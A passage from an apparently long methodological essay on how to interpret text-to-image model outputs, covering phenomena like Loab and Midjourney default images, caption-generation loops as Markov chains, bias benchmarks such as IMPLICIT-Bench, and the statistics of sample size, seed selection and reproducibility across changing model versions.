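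Daras and Dimakis offered a compatible conjecture that the phrases are adversarial examples, meaning inputs that the text encoder happens to convert to nearly the same numbers as the word "bird". The Conversation doubted that fragments were a complete explanation, partly because deleting single letters changed the pictures in very specific ways. But deleting a letter can change where the tokenizer splits the word, so the fragment explanation predicts roughly this result.

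Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested invented words on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The inspiration was "Crungus", a nonsense word for which several generators drew much the same creature in 2022. Fraser built 200 words from sound clusters with familiar associations in English, such as "cr-" (crash, crush) and "-oid" (android, humanoid), and compared them with 100 random pronounceable words, 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants and four known words. Fraser generated 16 pictures from each of the 354 words and used software to find each picture's nearest neighbour in the whole collection. A word's score was the share of its pictures whose nearest neighbour came from the same word. The words built from clusters averaged 0.37, the random words 0.21 and the consonant strings 0.14. The last two averages did not differ significantly,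 so pronounceability alone made little difference.

Seven of the 200 cluster words had a perfect score. Fraser rejected four of them because a real word explained the result. For example, "skogum" gave forests, and "skog" is Swedish for forest. The other three were "snudgeoid", which gave robots, "crashax", which gave dune buggies, and "broomix", which gave cartoon characters in the style of Asterix. Fraser believes the model constructed these pictures from sound patterns alone. However, Fraser rejected "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain "crash" and "groom", and the same rule would exclude "crashax" and "broomix". That leaves one unexplained perfect score among the 200 cluster words, compared with one among the 50 consonant strings. The averages still differ, but ordinary English words inside the invented ones may account for much of the difference.

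*Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) has a better design for this purpose because it fixes the prediction in advance. People tend to match "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. The study finds that in Stable Diffusion, invented words with "sharp" letters likewise give sharper pictures on average than those with "round" letters. This fits the definition of a learned association used so far because it has a stated attribute and a baseline, even though the words are meaningless.

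### Loab

In September 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson, known online as Supercomposite, described a woman who kept appearing in AI-generated images. Swanson had started with "Brando" as a negative prompt, which directs the generator away from what it names. The result resembled a logo, with a skyline and meaningless lettering. Swanson then used a description of the logo as a negative prompt, to see whether its opposite would be Marlon Brando. Instead the generator produced several pictures of what looked like the same haggard woman with reddened cheeks. Swanson called her Loab, after lettering in one of the pictures.

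A negative prompt reverses the sign of the guidance scale. In the idealised formula, the model then favours pictures in proportion to

p(image) / p(prompt | image)^w

which means ordinary pictures that fit the prompt badly. Almost every picture fits "skyline logo" badly, so the instruction rules out very little and requests nothing. A strong push away from the prompt might still send most draws to the few pictures that fit it worst of all. A close-up of a lined face is quite a good candidate for the picture least like a flat logo, which would make Loab an accident of that one prompt.

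Fraser's experiments offer some evidence on whether negative prompts lead to a recurring face. In one, Stable Diffusion 1.5 received the prompt "portrait of a woman, studio photography" and a negative prompt listing features of Marilyn Monroe. Software detected a face in seven of the ten pictures, and those faces barely resembled one another. Their average similarity was 0.07, compared with 0.25 when the prompt instead asked for the opposite features. Combining the two methods produced distorted, monstrous faces. With ten pictures per condition, this evidence is only suggestive, and Swanson's prompt, unlike Fraser's, did not ask for a portrait. Still, it counts against the idea that negative prompts in general lead to a recurring face.

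Most of Loab's later appearances have a simpler explanation, which is that Swanson used pictures of Loab as prompts. Swanson also combined them with other pictures and used the results as new prompts. Many of the resulting pictures were gory, and Loab's features returned over several rounds, sometimes after seeming to disappear. A generator that takes a picture as a prompt carries some of its features into the result. If the user keeps supplying Loab's portrait, her return doesn't show how often the model would draw her without it.

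Swanson did not name the tool, so nobody else can run the same prompts on it, and has remarked on an element of embellishment in the telling. If the account is accurate, one system produced several similar faces for one negative prompt, and pictures made from those faces resembled them. We don't know how often this would happen or how other prompts would compare. Swanson took the gore as a sign that something about this woman lies close to horrific imagery in the model. One could test this by combining twenty other portraits of distressed older women with the same pictures and counting the gory results. If they were as frequent as with Loab, the association would be between horror and a kind of face, which the model could easily have learned from film stills and posters.

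### Default images in Midjourney

Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the first systematic study of pictures that recur across unrelated prompts. They worked with Midjourney and wrote 130 prompts of six kinds:

- rare or invented personal names, such as "Kirk Kirkson"
- corrupted words, such as "tractoajrte"
- web addresses
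- words in Finnish and in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines
- glitch tokens, odd strings already known to make language models misbehave
- syllables and abbreviations

Each prompt produced four pictures, 520 in all. Two of the researchers sorted them by eye and found ten recurring motifs. One motif, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

The researchers' explanation is that Midjourney falls back on familiar visual elements when a prompt contains terms outside its training data. They looked for prompts that were rare or missing in a searchable index of 5.8 billion captioned pictures. But their set includes "www.facebook.com" and "YMCA", which must appear in many captions. These prompts are better described as text with no settled appearance, a possibility the researchers also allow for. A default image can therefore mean either that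 a word was missing from the training data or that it appeared there with pictures of every kind.

All 520 pictures also came from the same seed. If a prompt contributes almost nothing, the starting noise determines the picture, so two such prompts with the same noise will give nearly the same picture. When the researchers kept the prompt and changed the seed, they got different default images that shared only some motifs (portraits, birds, plants and clouds), and they concluded that a fixed seed was the best way to produce the effect. The Lady-Birdheads are therefore nearly identical partly because they share a seed.

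To find out whether the effect occurs in ordinary use, the researchers collected 189,432 short prompts that Midjourney users had posted between July 2022 and March 2025, along with the 757,728 resulting pictures. CLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a clustering program put pictures with nearly identical lists into groups of at least three. Many groups contained similar pictures because users had asked for the same thing, such as a dragon. To remove these, the researchers discarded every group in which one word occurred in at least half of the prompts, and then every group whose prompts a language model rated as too similar in meaning. This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 pictures, just under 5% of all the pictures collected. Half of the groups had five pictures or fewer, and the largest had 100.

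Some of these candidates are probably false. The program that compared the prompts' meanings was trained mainly on English, but fewer than half of the prompts were in English. It might well rate the Romanian and English words for the same animal as unrelated, and two correct pictures of that animal would then be mistaken for a default image. In a collection of this size, some images will also look alike by coincidence. Running the same procedure on prompts that the model plainly understands would show how many groups it finds when there are no default images.

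None of the ten motifs from the first experiment appeared in the large collection. This is consistent with the seed being important, since ordinary users get a random one. The large collection had its own recurring scenes, such as a figure on an endless staircase and a town on a floating island. These scenes differed between versions of Midjourney, although versions 3 and 4 shared some.

In the study's small survey, 48 people rated four pictures from 1 to 7, each shown with a prompt. One was shown with a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head, but the researchers had generated it with "Greagoft" in place of "raven". It averaged 4.9, slightly above the 4.6 for a picture generated from the prompt it was shown with. A picture generated with a nonsense word in place of "leaves and flowers" scored only 2.6, and a plain default image 2.4. The raven picture probably scored well because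 Midjourney's default images already include women with birds on their heads. When the default happens to match the request, viewers cannot tell that the model never received the word.

### Picture-caption loops

A prompt can also lose its content gradually. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They chose 100 starting prompts to be as different as possible and ran each at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random LLaVA's wording is, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

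One run began with a prompt about a prime minister poring over strategy documents. The first picture showed a man in front of newsprint, later ones showed people reading in a library, and the last showed a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or rustic buildings. The captions changed quickly at first, then after about 20 rounds changed by a steady amount each round. Hintze and colleagues called the result "visual elevator music" and sorted the 700 final captions into 12 motifs.

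The number 12 deserves less weight than the drift itself. It comes from k-means, which divides any data into however many groups the user specifies, and a rule of thumb for choosing that number. The same procedure gave mostly 15 to 20 groups when applied to each temperature separately. The whole collection cannot contain fewer distinct motifs than one of its parts, so the procedure must have grouped the captions more coarsely when there were more of them. One of the 12 groups, for example, covers both natural landscapes and animals.

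The captioner's instructions may also have contributed. LLaVA had to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which seems likely to favour storms, chandeliers and dramatic light over an office desk. Repeating the runs with a request for a bare list of objects would test this.

The researchers also combined four generators with four captioners and ran each pair from 40 starting prompts. All the pairs again ended in clusters of generic pictures, with slight differences between them, so the convergence did not depend on one pair of models. The choice of captioner accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. The generator could still have a larger effect on where a run ends, because these figures cover only the size of the changes between rounds and come from comparing captions, which the captioner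 writes.

A few runs went on for up to 1,000 rounds. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* that the pictures became consistent after around 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze and colleagues explored these long runs only superficially, so it is unknown how often the switches occur.

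### The loop as a Markov chain

The loop is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The generator receives only the latest caption, so if that caption leaves out the prime minister, the prime minister can reappear only by chance.

Suppose there are just two motifs, a lighthouse and a palace. In each round a lighthouse turns into a palace with probability a = 0.002, and a palace turns into a lighthouse with probability b = 0.001. In the long run, the share of lighthouses is

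π = b / (a + b) = 1/3

whatever the starting picture. The probability of a lighthouse after n rounds is

p_n = π + (p_0 − π) × (1 − a − b)^n

where p_0 is 1 for a run that starts with a lighthouse and 0 for one that starts with a palace. After 100 rounds the first run still shows a lighthouse with probability 83%, and the second with probability 9%. After 1,000 rounds the figures are 37% and 32%, so the start has almost ceased to matter.

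With these numbers a lighthouse lasts 500 rounds on average, so it would look stable over 100 rounds but would probably vanish within 1,000. We would therefore expect late jumps if each motif is very likely, but not certain, to survive a round. If real motifs last this long, the 700 end points at round 100 mostly depend on which motif each run happened to reach first, and the tally of motifs at that point may not match their long-run shares.

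The long-run shares depend on a and b, the rates at which one motif turns into the other, so they don't measure how common lighthouses are in the training data either. A motif has a larger share when the captioner describes it in words that lead the generator to draw it again. This happens easily with a lighthouse in a storm, because a few words specify nearly everything in the picture. A prime minister's worry over a peace deal is harder to reproduce from a caption, however many such photographs the training data contain.

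How much of a picture appears to survive the loop also depends on the measure used. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ran similar loops from photographs of six subjects, including elephants, trains and toilets. The toilet runs were the most stable by the study's similarity measures, yet from the tenth round onwards fewer than 40% of their pictures contained a toilet.

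### When a loop recovers a prior

Hintze and colleagues cite 2007 work by Griffiths and Kalish on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the one before. Such a chain can reveal what its members bring to it. Suppose every learner starts with the same prior p(h), a probability for each hypothesis h before seeing any data. Each learner sees data d, samples a hypothesis from its updated probabilities p(h | d), and produces new data from p(d | h) for the next learner. The chain then converges to the prior, whatever data the first learner saw.

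The proof takes two steps. If a learner's hypothesis follows the prior, the data that this learner produces follow

p(d) = Σ_h p(d | h) p(h)

and the next learner picks hypothesis h′ with probability

Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′)

which is the prior again. Once the chain has reached the prior it stays there, and under mild conditions it gets there from any start. Experiments with people fit the theory quite well. In one that Hintze and colleagues cite, people passed on relationships between two quantities, and the chains drifted towards positive straight lines whatever the first person had seen.

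It is tempting to treat the picture loop in the same way, with the picture as the hypothesis and the caption as the data, and to conclude that lighthouses and palaces are the generator's prior. This would require the generator's p(image | caption) and the captioner's p(caption | image) to be two halves of one joint distribution. Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA are separate models, so there is no reason why they should be. The experiment also altered both halves: the generator ran with a guidance scale of 7.5, and the captioner had a word limit, a prescribed style and a range of temperatures. (Researchers who recover a judge model's prior by Gibbs sampling avoid the first problem by having one model make all the choices.)

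The two-motif example shows how far the end point can be from what the generator itself tends to draw. If the generator draws every caption correctly, the motif changes only when the captioner makes a mistake. If the captioner mistakes lighthouses for palaces twice as often as the reverse, two thirds of the pictures end up showing palaces. With the same generator and a captioner that has the opposite tendency, two thirds would show lighthouses.

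Hintze attributes the convergence largely to dataset bias, since what the training pictures have in common is what people photograph. This is plausible, and both models learned from such pictures. Hintze leaves it to future work to retrain the models on different data and see whether the motifs change. Until someone does, the 12 motifs describe only these two models under one set of instructions.

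### Drift in age and sex

Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, used picture-caption loops to study people instead of scenery. Some loops started from a prompt such as "a person feeling happy", others from a photograph of somebody showing an emotion or doing an activity. The people in the pictures became younger in both the emotion and activity loops, and more female-presenting, mainly in the emotion loops.

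The captioner's instructions, which were to describe only the person's activity or emotion and ignore everything else, largely explain how this can happen. A caption that follows them may well omit age and sex, leaving a neutral prompt for which the generator has to supply both. When the caption omits an attribute, one round is enough to replace the original value with whatever the generator draws by default, and the study's large-scale experiments use a single loop.

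Comparing emotions with activities helps separate defaults from associations. A shift towards youth that appears with both emotions and activities looks like a default. A shift towards women that appears mainly with emotions looks more like an association between women and emotional expression, because the activities serve as a baseline. But the two sets of loops started from different collections of photographs. If one set started with a larger share of men, it had more room to shift towards women, so the comparison should include the shares at the end of the loop as well as the size of the shift.

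### A strong association or none

A recurring image can mean opposite things, depending on whether it recurs for one concept or across unrelated prompts. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image models depict abstract concepts, includes three pictures of "marriage" from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in which wedding rings and hearts recur. For "freedom", the same model repeated open arms and released birds. Lady-Birdhead, however, appears for Finnish nouns, misspelt prompts for tractors and invented surnames.

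A researcher can test whether a motif is associated with a prompt by changing the prompt. A motif that appears in 90% of the pictures for one prompt has no association with it if unrelated prompts produce the motif just as often. Generating more pictures from the same prompt cannot show this, since the motif will keep appearing either way. The rings and hearts pass the test at least in part, because arms and birds replaced them when the word changed. Lady-Birdhead fails it, and there are no comparison prompts for testing Loab.

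The "Apoploe" phrase is an intermediate case. It produced images of flying things more often than the other strings did, so it had some association with them. That association probably came from fragments of the phrase, and guidance probably made a weak link look strong. In the loops, runs that started from very different prompts reached the same motifs, so a cathedral at round 100 gives almost no evidence about the prompt at round 0.

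A motif can be informative even when it has no association with the prompt. Simonen and colleagues suggest using default images to study a model's biases without the influence of a prompt. The many portraits of women among these images indicate that Midjourney tends to draw such portraits when the text gives no direction, but not why. The tendency could come from the training pictures, later tuning, or a prompt rewriter that replaces an unknown word with something users are likely to prefer.

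## Selection, sample size and repeatability

When people post a striking generated picture, the system usually did return it for the prompt they give. Their claim about what the model has learned can still be false, because a learned association is a matter of frequency and they rarely mention how many other pictures they saw first. Even a careful count may be hard to check a year later if the company has replaced the model.

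### Rare pictures and small samples

If a system returns some kind of picture with probability p on each try, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A picture that occurs once in 50 tries on average (p = 0.02) has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 40 tries and an 87% chance in 100. A user who keeps trying until it appears can then post it with an accurate caption. Across a large user base, rare pictures appear even if no one tries repeatedly. At 4 billion images a week, OpenAI's users would receive about 4,000 examples a week of something that happens once in a million pictures.

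Keeping the best of several pictures is harmless when the question is whether a model can draw something at all. Surge AI describes a bet of this kind, which the blog Astral Codex Ten made in June 2022. A model would get ten tries at each of five difficult prompts, one of them for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The blog would win if at least one of the ten pictures was perfectly correct for at least three of the prompts. If a model drew each scene correctly one time in ten, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding on any given prompt, and the blog would have a 77% chance of winning. The bet was fair because both sides knew the rule beforehand, but a reader who saw only the winning pictures would think the model far more reliable than 10%.

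A small sample can also miss an attribute that the model does draw. If none of 12 pictures shows an attribute, its true rate can still be about 22%, because at that rate 12 pictures without it have a probability of 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Women make up 22% of American surgeons in the labour figures used in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). Twelve men in twelve pictures of surgeons are therefore barely enough to conclude that a model draws women less often than they occur in the profession. For larger samples, this upper limit is about 3/n after n pictures without the attribute, or 3% for 100 pictures.

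Four pictures in ten are compatible with any true rate from about 12% to 74%. These are the limits of an exact 95% interval. At a rate of 12%, four or more out of ten would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 74%, four or fewer would be equally rare. So someone who counts four sad robots in ten pictures doesn't yet know whether most of the robots are sad. In larger samples the margin of error is roughly

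1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is at most 9.8 percentage points for 100 pictures and 4.9 for 400, the number that Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated for each prompt and system.

All of this assumes that the images are independent samples. Twenty images from a single chat may not be, because the system can take the earlier images into account when it generates the later ones. One image from each of twenty new conversations is a safer sample.

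### Choosing the seed, the wording and the post

In a diffusion model, the seed affects a picture's overall look and composition as well as its small details. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found that certain seeds consistently give greyscale pictures, borders or large areas of sky, and that seeds also affect where objects are placed and how big they are. If someone makes one picture of "an old man" and one of "a young man" from different seeds, and only the first comes out greyscale, the lack of colour would look like an association with age. Using the same seeds for both prompts removes this difference, but it takes many seeds to be sure the result does not depend on the quirks of one.

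*Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) describes methods that pick, from a large pool, the seeds that consistently give good pictures. It also points out that errors from bad seeds were easy to recognise in Stable Diffusion 1.4, while in newer models such pictures look convincing at first glance. This matters for interpretation because viewers are more likely to find meaning in a mistake that looks deliberate.

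Trying many wordings has the same effect as trying many seeds. Ten wordings with ten pictures each make a hundred tries, so a one-in-50 picture is again 87% likely to turn up somewhere. Users are also more tempted to interpret wordings, because a successful one looks like a discovery. If a system draws a sad robot 30% of the time however the user phrases the request, a grid of four pictures will show four sad robots 0.8% of the time, and a user who tries 100 wordings has a 56% chance of finding at least one that "always" gives sad robots. Four new pictures with that wording would usually show whether it really has this effect. The dispute over DALL·E 2's hidden vocabulary was partly about this problem.

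A retest does not correct for selective choice of prompts when different wordings really do produce different results. Balestri found that GPT Image 1.5 drew men more than 90% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone". A writer could use hundreds of accurately captioned pictures to argue that the system's default person is a man, or that it is a woman. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) automates this kind of selection with a program that searches for prompts that raise the measured bias. When the researchers set it to search strongly for male bias, it almost eliminated prompts that gave mostly women, mainly by adding new words associated with men. Developers can use such a search to find weaknesses, but a percentage calculated from its prompts would not describe the results of prompts that people ordinarily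 write.

One remedy is to fix several wordings in advance and report the results for all of them. Gupta and Brown did this with 8,000 pictures, covering 20 occupations, five neutral wordings, 20 fixed seeds and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings. This standard deviation averaged 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 13.3 points in version 3 Medium. They conclude that the newer models depend more on phrasing.

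Much of that spread may be chance, because each share comes from only 20 pictures. If all five wordings had the same true share of 80% men, the measured shares would still have a standard deviation of about 9 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09). The standard deviation would be 11 points at a true share of 50%, and smaller for occupations that a model draws almost entirely as men. Version 3 Medium drew a more even mix than the older versions, so chance alone would produce some of the increase in spread. Using the same seeds for every wording may have reduced this noise, but the paper does not separate the effect of chance from the effect of wording.

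Gupta and Brown also corrected for the number of significance tests they ran, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than (k/m) × 5%, where k is its position in the order. That p-value and all the smaller ones count as significant. Nine of their ten tests were significant under this procedure. Such a correction covers only the tests that researchers count, so it doesn't account for wordings that somebody tried and forgot.

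Their comparison of Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which they label exploratory, has a subtler selection problem. It covers only the five occupations that were most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion pictures. For these occupations, GPT-image-1 drew 68.5% men, against 84.5% for Stable Diffusion. Choosing the occupations where Stable Diffusion did worst favours GPT-image-1, which could be just as stereotyped about different ones.

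The last selection takes place when people decide what to share. Imagine that 5% of a chatbot's self-portraits show a miserable robot, and that users post half of those but only one in a hundred of the others. The share of miserable robots among the posts is then

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

Counting the posts more carefully would only confirm the 72%. Viral chatbot comics that other users failed to reproduce were selected this way. Academic findings are also selected, though less strongly, because a test that finds nothing is harder to publish.

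### IMPLICIT-Bench

Dai, Liu and colleagues built *IMPLICIT-Bench* (September 2026) to test whether an image model follows a request that contradicts its default as reliably as one that agrees with it. They chose prompts by looking at the pictures, then generated new pictures from a sample of those prompts, so the benchmark shows the size of a selection effect in real data.

The prompts came from two collections of stereotyped sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which other researchers had built to test language models. A language model turned each pair of sentences into a scene with three prompts, which gave 4,705 candidate triplets. In one triplet, the neutral prompt describes a person sprinting on a track field, the stereotype prompt describes a Black person doing so, and the anti-stereotype prompt describes a White person.

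An open image model, Qwen-Image, then drew every prompt from three seeds, making nine pictures per triplet. Two judge models, which are vision-language models used here to score pictures, rated how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. For each seed, Dai and colleagues calculated a "lean",

Δ = |s_neutral − s_anti| − |s_neutral − s_stereo|

where s is the score of the picture in question. If the neutral picture scores 4, the stereotype picture 5 and the anti-stereotype picture 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. A positive lean means that the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. They kept a triplet if either judge gave it a positive average over the three seeds, which left 1,831 of the 4,705.

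The selection is reasonable, because one cannot test whether a request overcomes a default where there is none, but some triplets pass it by luck. If 1,000 prompts each give a stereotyped picture exactly half the time, and three pictures are generated per prompt, about 125 prompts will give three stereotyped pictures. A benchmark made of those 125 would contain only stereotyped pictures, but with three new seeds per prompt the share would fall to about 50%.

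Dai and colleagues tested their own selection by drawing 300 kept and 300 rejected triplets at random and generating them again from three new seeds. The results, as scored by the judge Qwen3-VL, were:

| | Mean lean, original seeds | Mean lean, new seeds | Leaning to the stereotype, original seeds | Leaning to the stereotype, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | +1.73 | +1.20 | 86.6% | 61.2% |
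| Rejected | −2.54 | −1.61 | 0% | 8.7% |

(The 86.6% is below 100% because the other judge had let some triplets in.) The kept triplets lost about three tenths of their lean, and the rejected ones moved the opposite way, also towards the middle. This is regression to the mean, which is expected if chance partly determined which triplets were kept. Most of the lean remained, so the kept triplets do differ from the rejected ones.

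The amount of luck depends on the number of seeds. Leans from two single seeds correlated at r = 0.62, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k seeds:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three seeds this is 0.83, where 1 would mean no noise at all. Ten seeds would raise it to 0.94.

The main result concerns the explicit requests. Dai and colleagues grouped the triplets by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, and counted how often Qwen-Image drew what the other two prompts asked for:

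| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Triplets | Stereotype requested and drawn | Anti-stereotype requested and drawn | Anti-stereotype requested, stereotype drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Where the default was strongest, requests that agreed with it succeeded 97% of the time and requests that contradicted it succeeded 54% of the time. The 97% is weak evidence that the model follows requests, because a model that draws a man for "a mover" anyway will satisfy a request for a man whether or not the extra word has any effect. Contradicting requests failed most often in the group without a default, probably because it contains many attributes that are hard to draw, so failures did not become more common as the default got stronger. The last column is better evidence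 that the default interferes with contradicting requests. With a strong default, the model drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures that were supposed to show its opposite, and it drew a man in every sampled picture for which the request was a woman mover.

Selection could have produced this pattern too. For the retest, Dai and colleagues grouped the 300 kept triplets by their old neutral pictures and counted successes only in the new ones. The strongest group again showed a large difference, 97.6% against 51.9%. Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used in the selection, gave 96.4% against 37.8% when grouped by its own defaults. The association between strong defaults and failed requests is therefore solid, but, as Dai and colleagues note, grouping triplets this way doesn't establish that the default causes the failures.

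The exact percentages depend on the judge, so a report that quotes them without naming the judge is incomplete. Qwen3-VL labelled 52.5% of the neutral pictures as showing the stereotype and 5.4% as showing the anti-stereotype, while GPT-5.4 labelled 37.0% and 3.5%. The two judges chose opposite attributes in only 0.8% of pictures, but GPT-5.4 much more often labelled a picture as showing neither. With both judges, the ratio of stereotype to anti-stereotype was about ten to one. When Qwen3-VL did the grouping and GPT-5.4 labelled the requested pictures, the difference in the strongest group shrank from 44 points to 33.

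Some attributes cannot be read reliably from a picture. One triplet asks for a person with autism at a birthday party, and another for a gay man painting in a studio. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, both explicit requests in a triplet succeeded in at most 12% of cases, and the judges found that more than 70% of the neutral pictures showed neither attribute. A low rate of stereotypes in these categories does not mean that the model has no association, since a picture would seldom reveal one. Dai and colleagues keep these 151 triplets in the benchmark but advise against inferring from a low rate that the association is absent.

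The results also depend on the scenes. A prompt can hint at an attribute without stating it, and a language model that checked 300 of the candidates classified only 37% of the neutral scenes as free of such hints. When Dai and colleagues generated the same subjects in a second scene, or as a plain "photo of" the subject, the strength of the lean changed and sometimes its direction did too, so a finding about movers carrying boxes may not hold for movers at lunch.

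### Why a sound finding may be impossible to repeat

Dai and colleagues could run their retest because anyone can download Qwen-Image, set the seed to 42 and get the same starting noise. They also generated pictures with two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, but there the seed numbers only varied the request. Nobody can recreate an individual picture from such a system, so a repetition can only compare frequencies, and small samples make that comparison nearly useless. For example, if six of ten pictures showed a sad robot one month and two of ten did the next, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test).

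The system may also have changed under the same name. OpenAI lets developers choose between an undated model name and a dated snapshot, such as the 8 September 2026 version of *gpt-image-2.5-flare*. A dated name is the better choice, but parts of the system can still change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), in August the company added transparent backgrounds to gpt-image-2, including its April snapshot. This changed the software around the trained network, though the network itself may well have stayed the same.

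Language models show more clearly how far such changes can shift a result. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The audit ran three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. Of the four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third had been withdrawn from the service used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was only about four fifths as large. Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model. The successors of the retired models also favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts.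 If image models behave similarly, the direction of a bias will stay the same for longer than its size.

The models used to judge images also change over time. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired image understanding in two language models released three days earlier, and recommended that customers rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had used those models to label generated pictures might have mistaken a change in the labelling for a change in the pictures.

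ChatGPT's own image generator has changed five times since DALL·E 3:

| In use from | Image generator | Main API model | Removal from the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | DALL·E 3 | dall-e-3 | 12 May 2026 |
| 10 April 2025 | GPT‑4o image generation | gpt-image-1 | 23 October 2026 |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | gpt-image-1.5 | 1 December 2026 |
| 21 April 2026 | Images 2.0 | gpt-image-2 | 10 February 2027 |
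| 8 September 2026 | Images 2.5 | gpt-image-2.5 (Flare and Sunburst) | None announced |
| 4 November 2026 | Images 2.6 | gpt-image-2.6 (Flare and Sunburst) | None announced |

GPT‑4o's pictures became ChatGPT's default on the first date, according to IBTimes UK. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* dates the December model. The 2026 launches appear in OpenAI's announcements, including *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) and *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same list show the removals.

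Images 2.5 was the newest model for eight weeks, less time than most journals need to review a paper. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before removing an image model from the API, barring safety or legal concerns. That is enough time to finish an experiment but seldom enough for someone else to read about it and repeat it. GPT Image 1 Mini, which KhudaBukhsh's team asked to make faces "look gay", had the same removal date as GPT Image 1.5.

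*The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) rests on 4,800 pictures, far more than most probing uses, and on a well-chosen comparison between prompts with and without rewriting. But it describes DALL·E 3, which left the API 14 months after the paper's last revision, and IBTimes UK calls it unclear whether today's ChatGPT draws farms in the same way. The researchers have published their pictures and data, so others can still recount the cows, apply a different judge or look for something the study missed, but they can't add a new prompt or generate more pictures. Ordinary users may have lost even their existing pictures when DALL·E disappeared from ChatGPT in August 2026, although Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* warned them to download their creations first.

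Even on the same day, two people using ChatGPT may not be working under the same conditions. It can draw on memories of earlier chats, and since Images 2.6 it can also retain reference pictures between requests, as ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports. Since September, users have been able to include the prompt when they share a picture. This makes it easier for others to try the same words, but with their own memories and reference pictures. OpenAI also changes the filters. It added safeguards with Images 2.5, so a prompt that worked in August could fail in September for reasons unrelated to what the image model had learned.

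### What to record

A useful report lets readers work out the denominator and recreate the conditions as far as the company allows. It should contain:

- **Prompts:** the exact text of every prompt tried, including discarded ones, and the rewritten version if the system returns it.
- **Counts:** the number of pictures per prompt, and the number of refusals and errors.
- **Model:** the full name with its dated snapshot, the date of each request, and whether it went through an app or the API.
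- **Account:** whether memory was on, what came earlier in the conversation, and any reference pictures.
- **Settings:** the size, quality and thinking mode, and for open models the seeds, guidance scale and number of steps.
- **Labels:** the definition of the attribute, and who or what applied it, with the judge model's version and instructions.
- **Selection:** the rule by which the author chose the pictures shown, and a place where readers can find all the others.

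Studies should count refusals because they can bias the sample. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral requests in IMPLICIT-Bench, mostly in the race, religion and profession categories. Its average score therefore covers only the requests that produced a picture, and may look better or worse than it would have if every request had produced one.

The list of settings to report keeps growing. Images 2.6, for example, has a planning control called "complexity" that is separate from the older quality setting, as Mediasat explains. Reporting even minor settings can help readers check a result. Gupta and Brown report that they ran all four versions of Stable Diffusion at 512 × 512 pixels, but SDXL, the version in which they found the strongest male skew, was designed for 1,024 × 1,024. Because they reported the size, a reader can ask whether the skew comes partly from using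 the smaller size, and can rerun the experiment to find out.

Facchini proposes that providers name the model version in every response, because users otherwise can't tell when a model has been replaced. Until providers do this, a researcher can run the same small set of prompts at the start and end of every experiment. If the frequencies for those prompts shift by more than would be expected by chance, the system probably changed in between.

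### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

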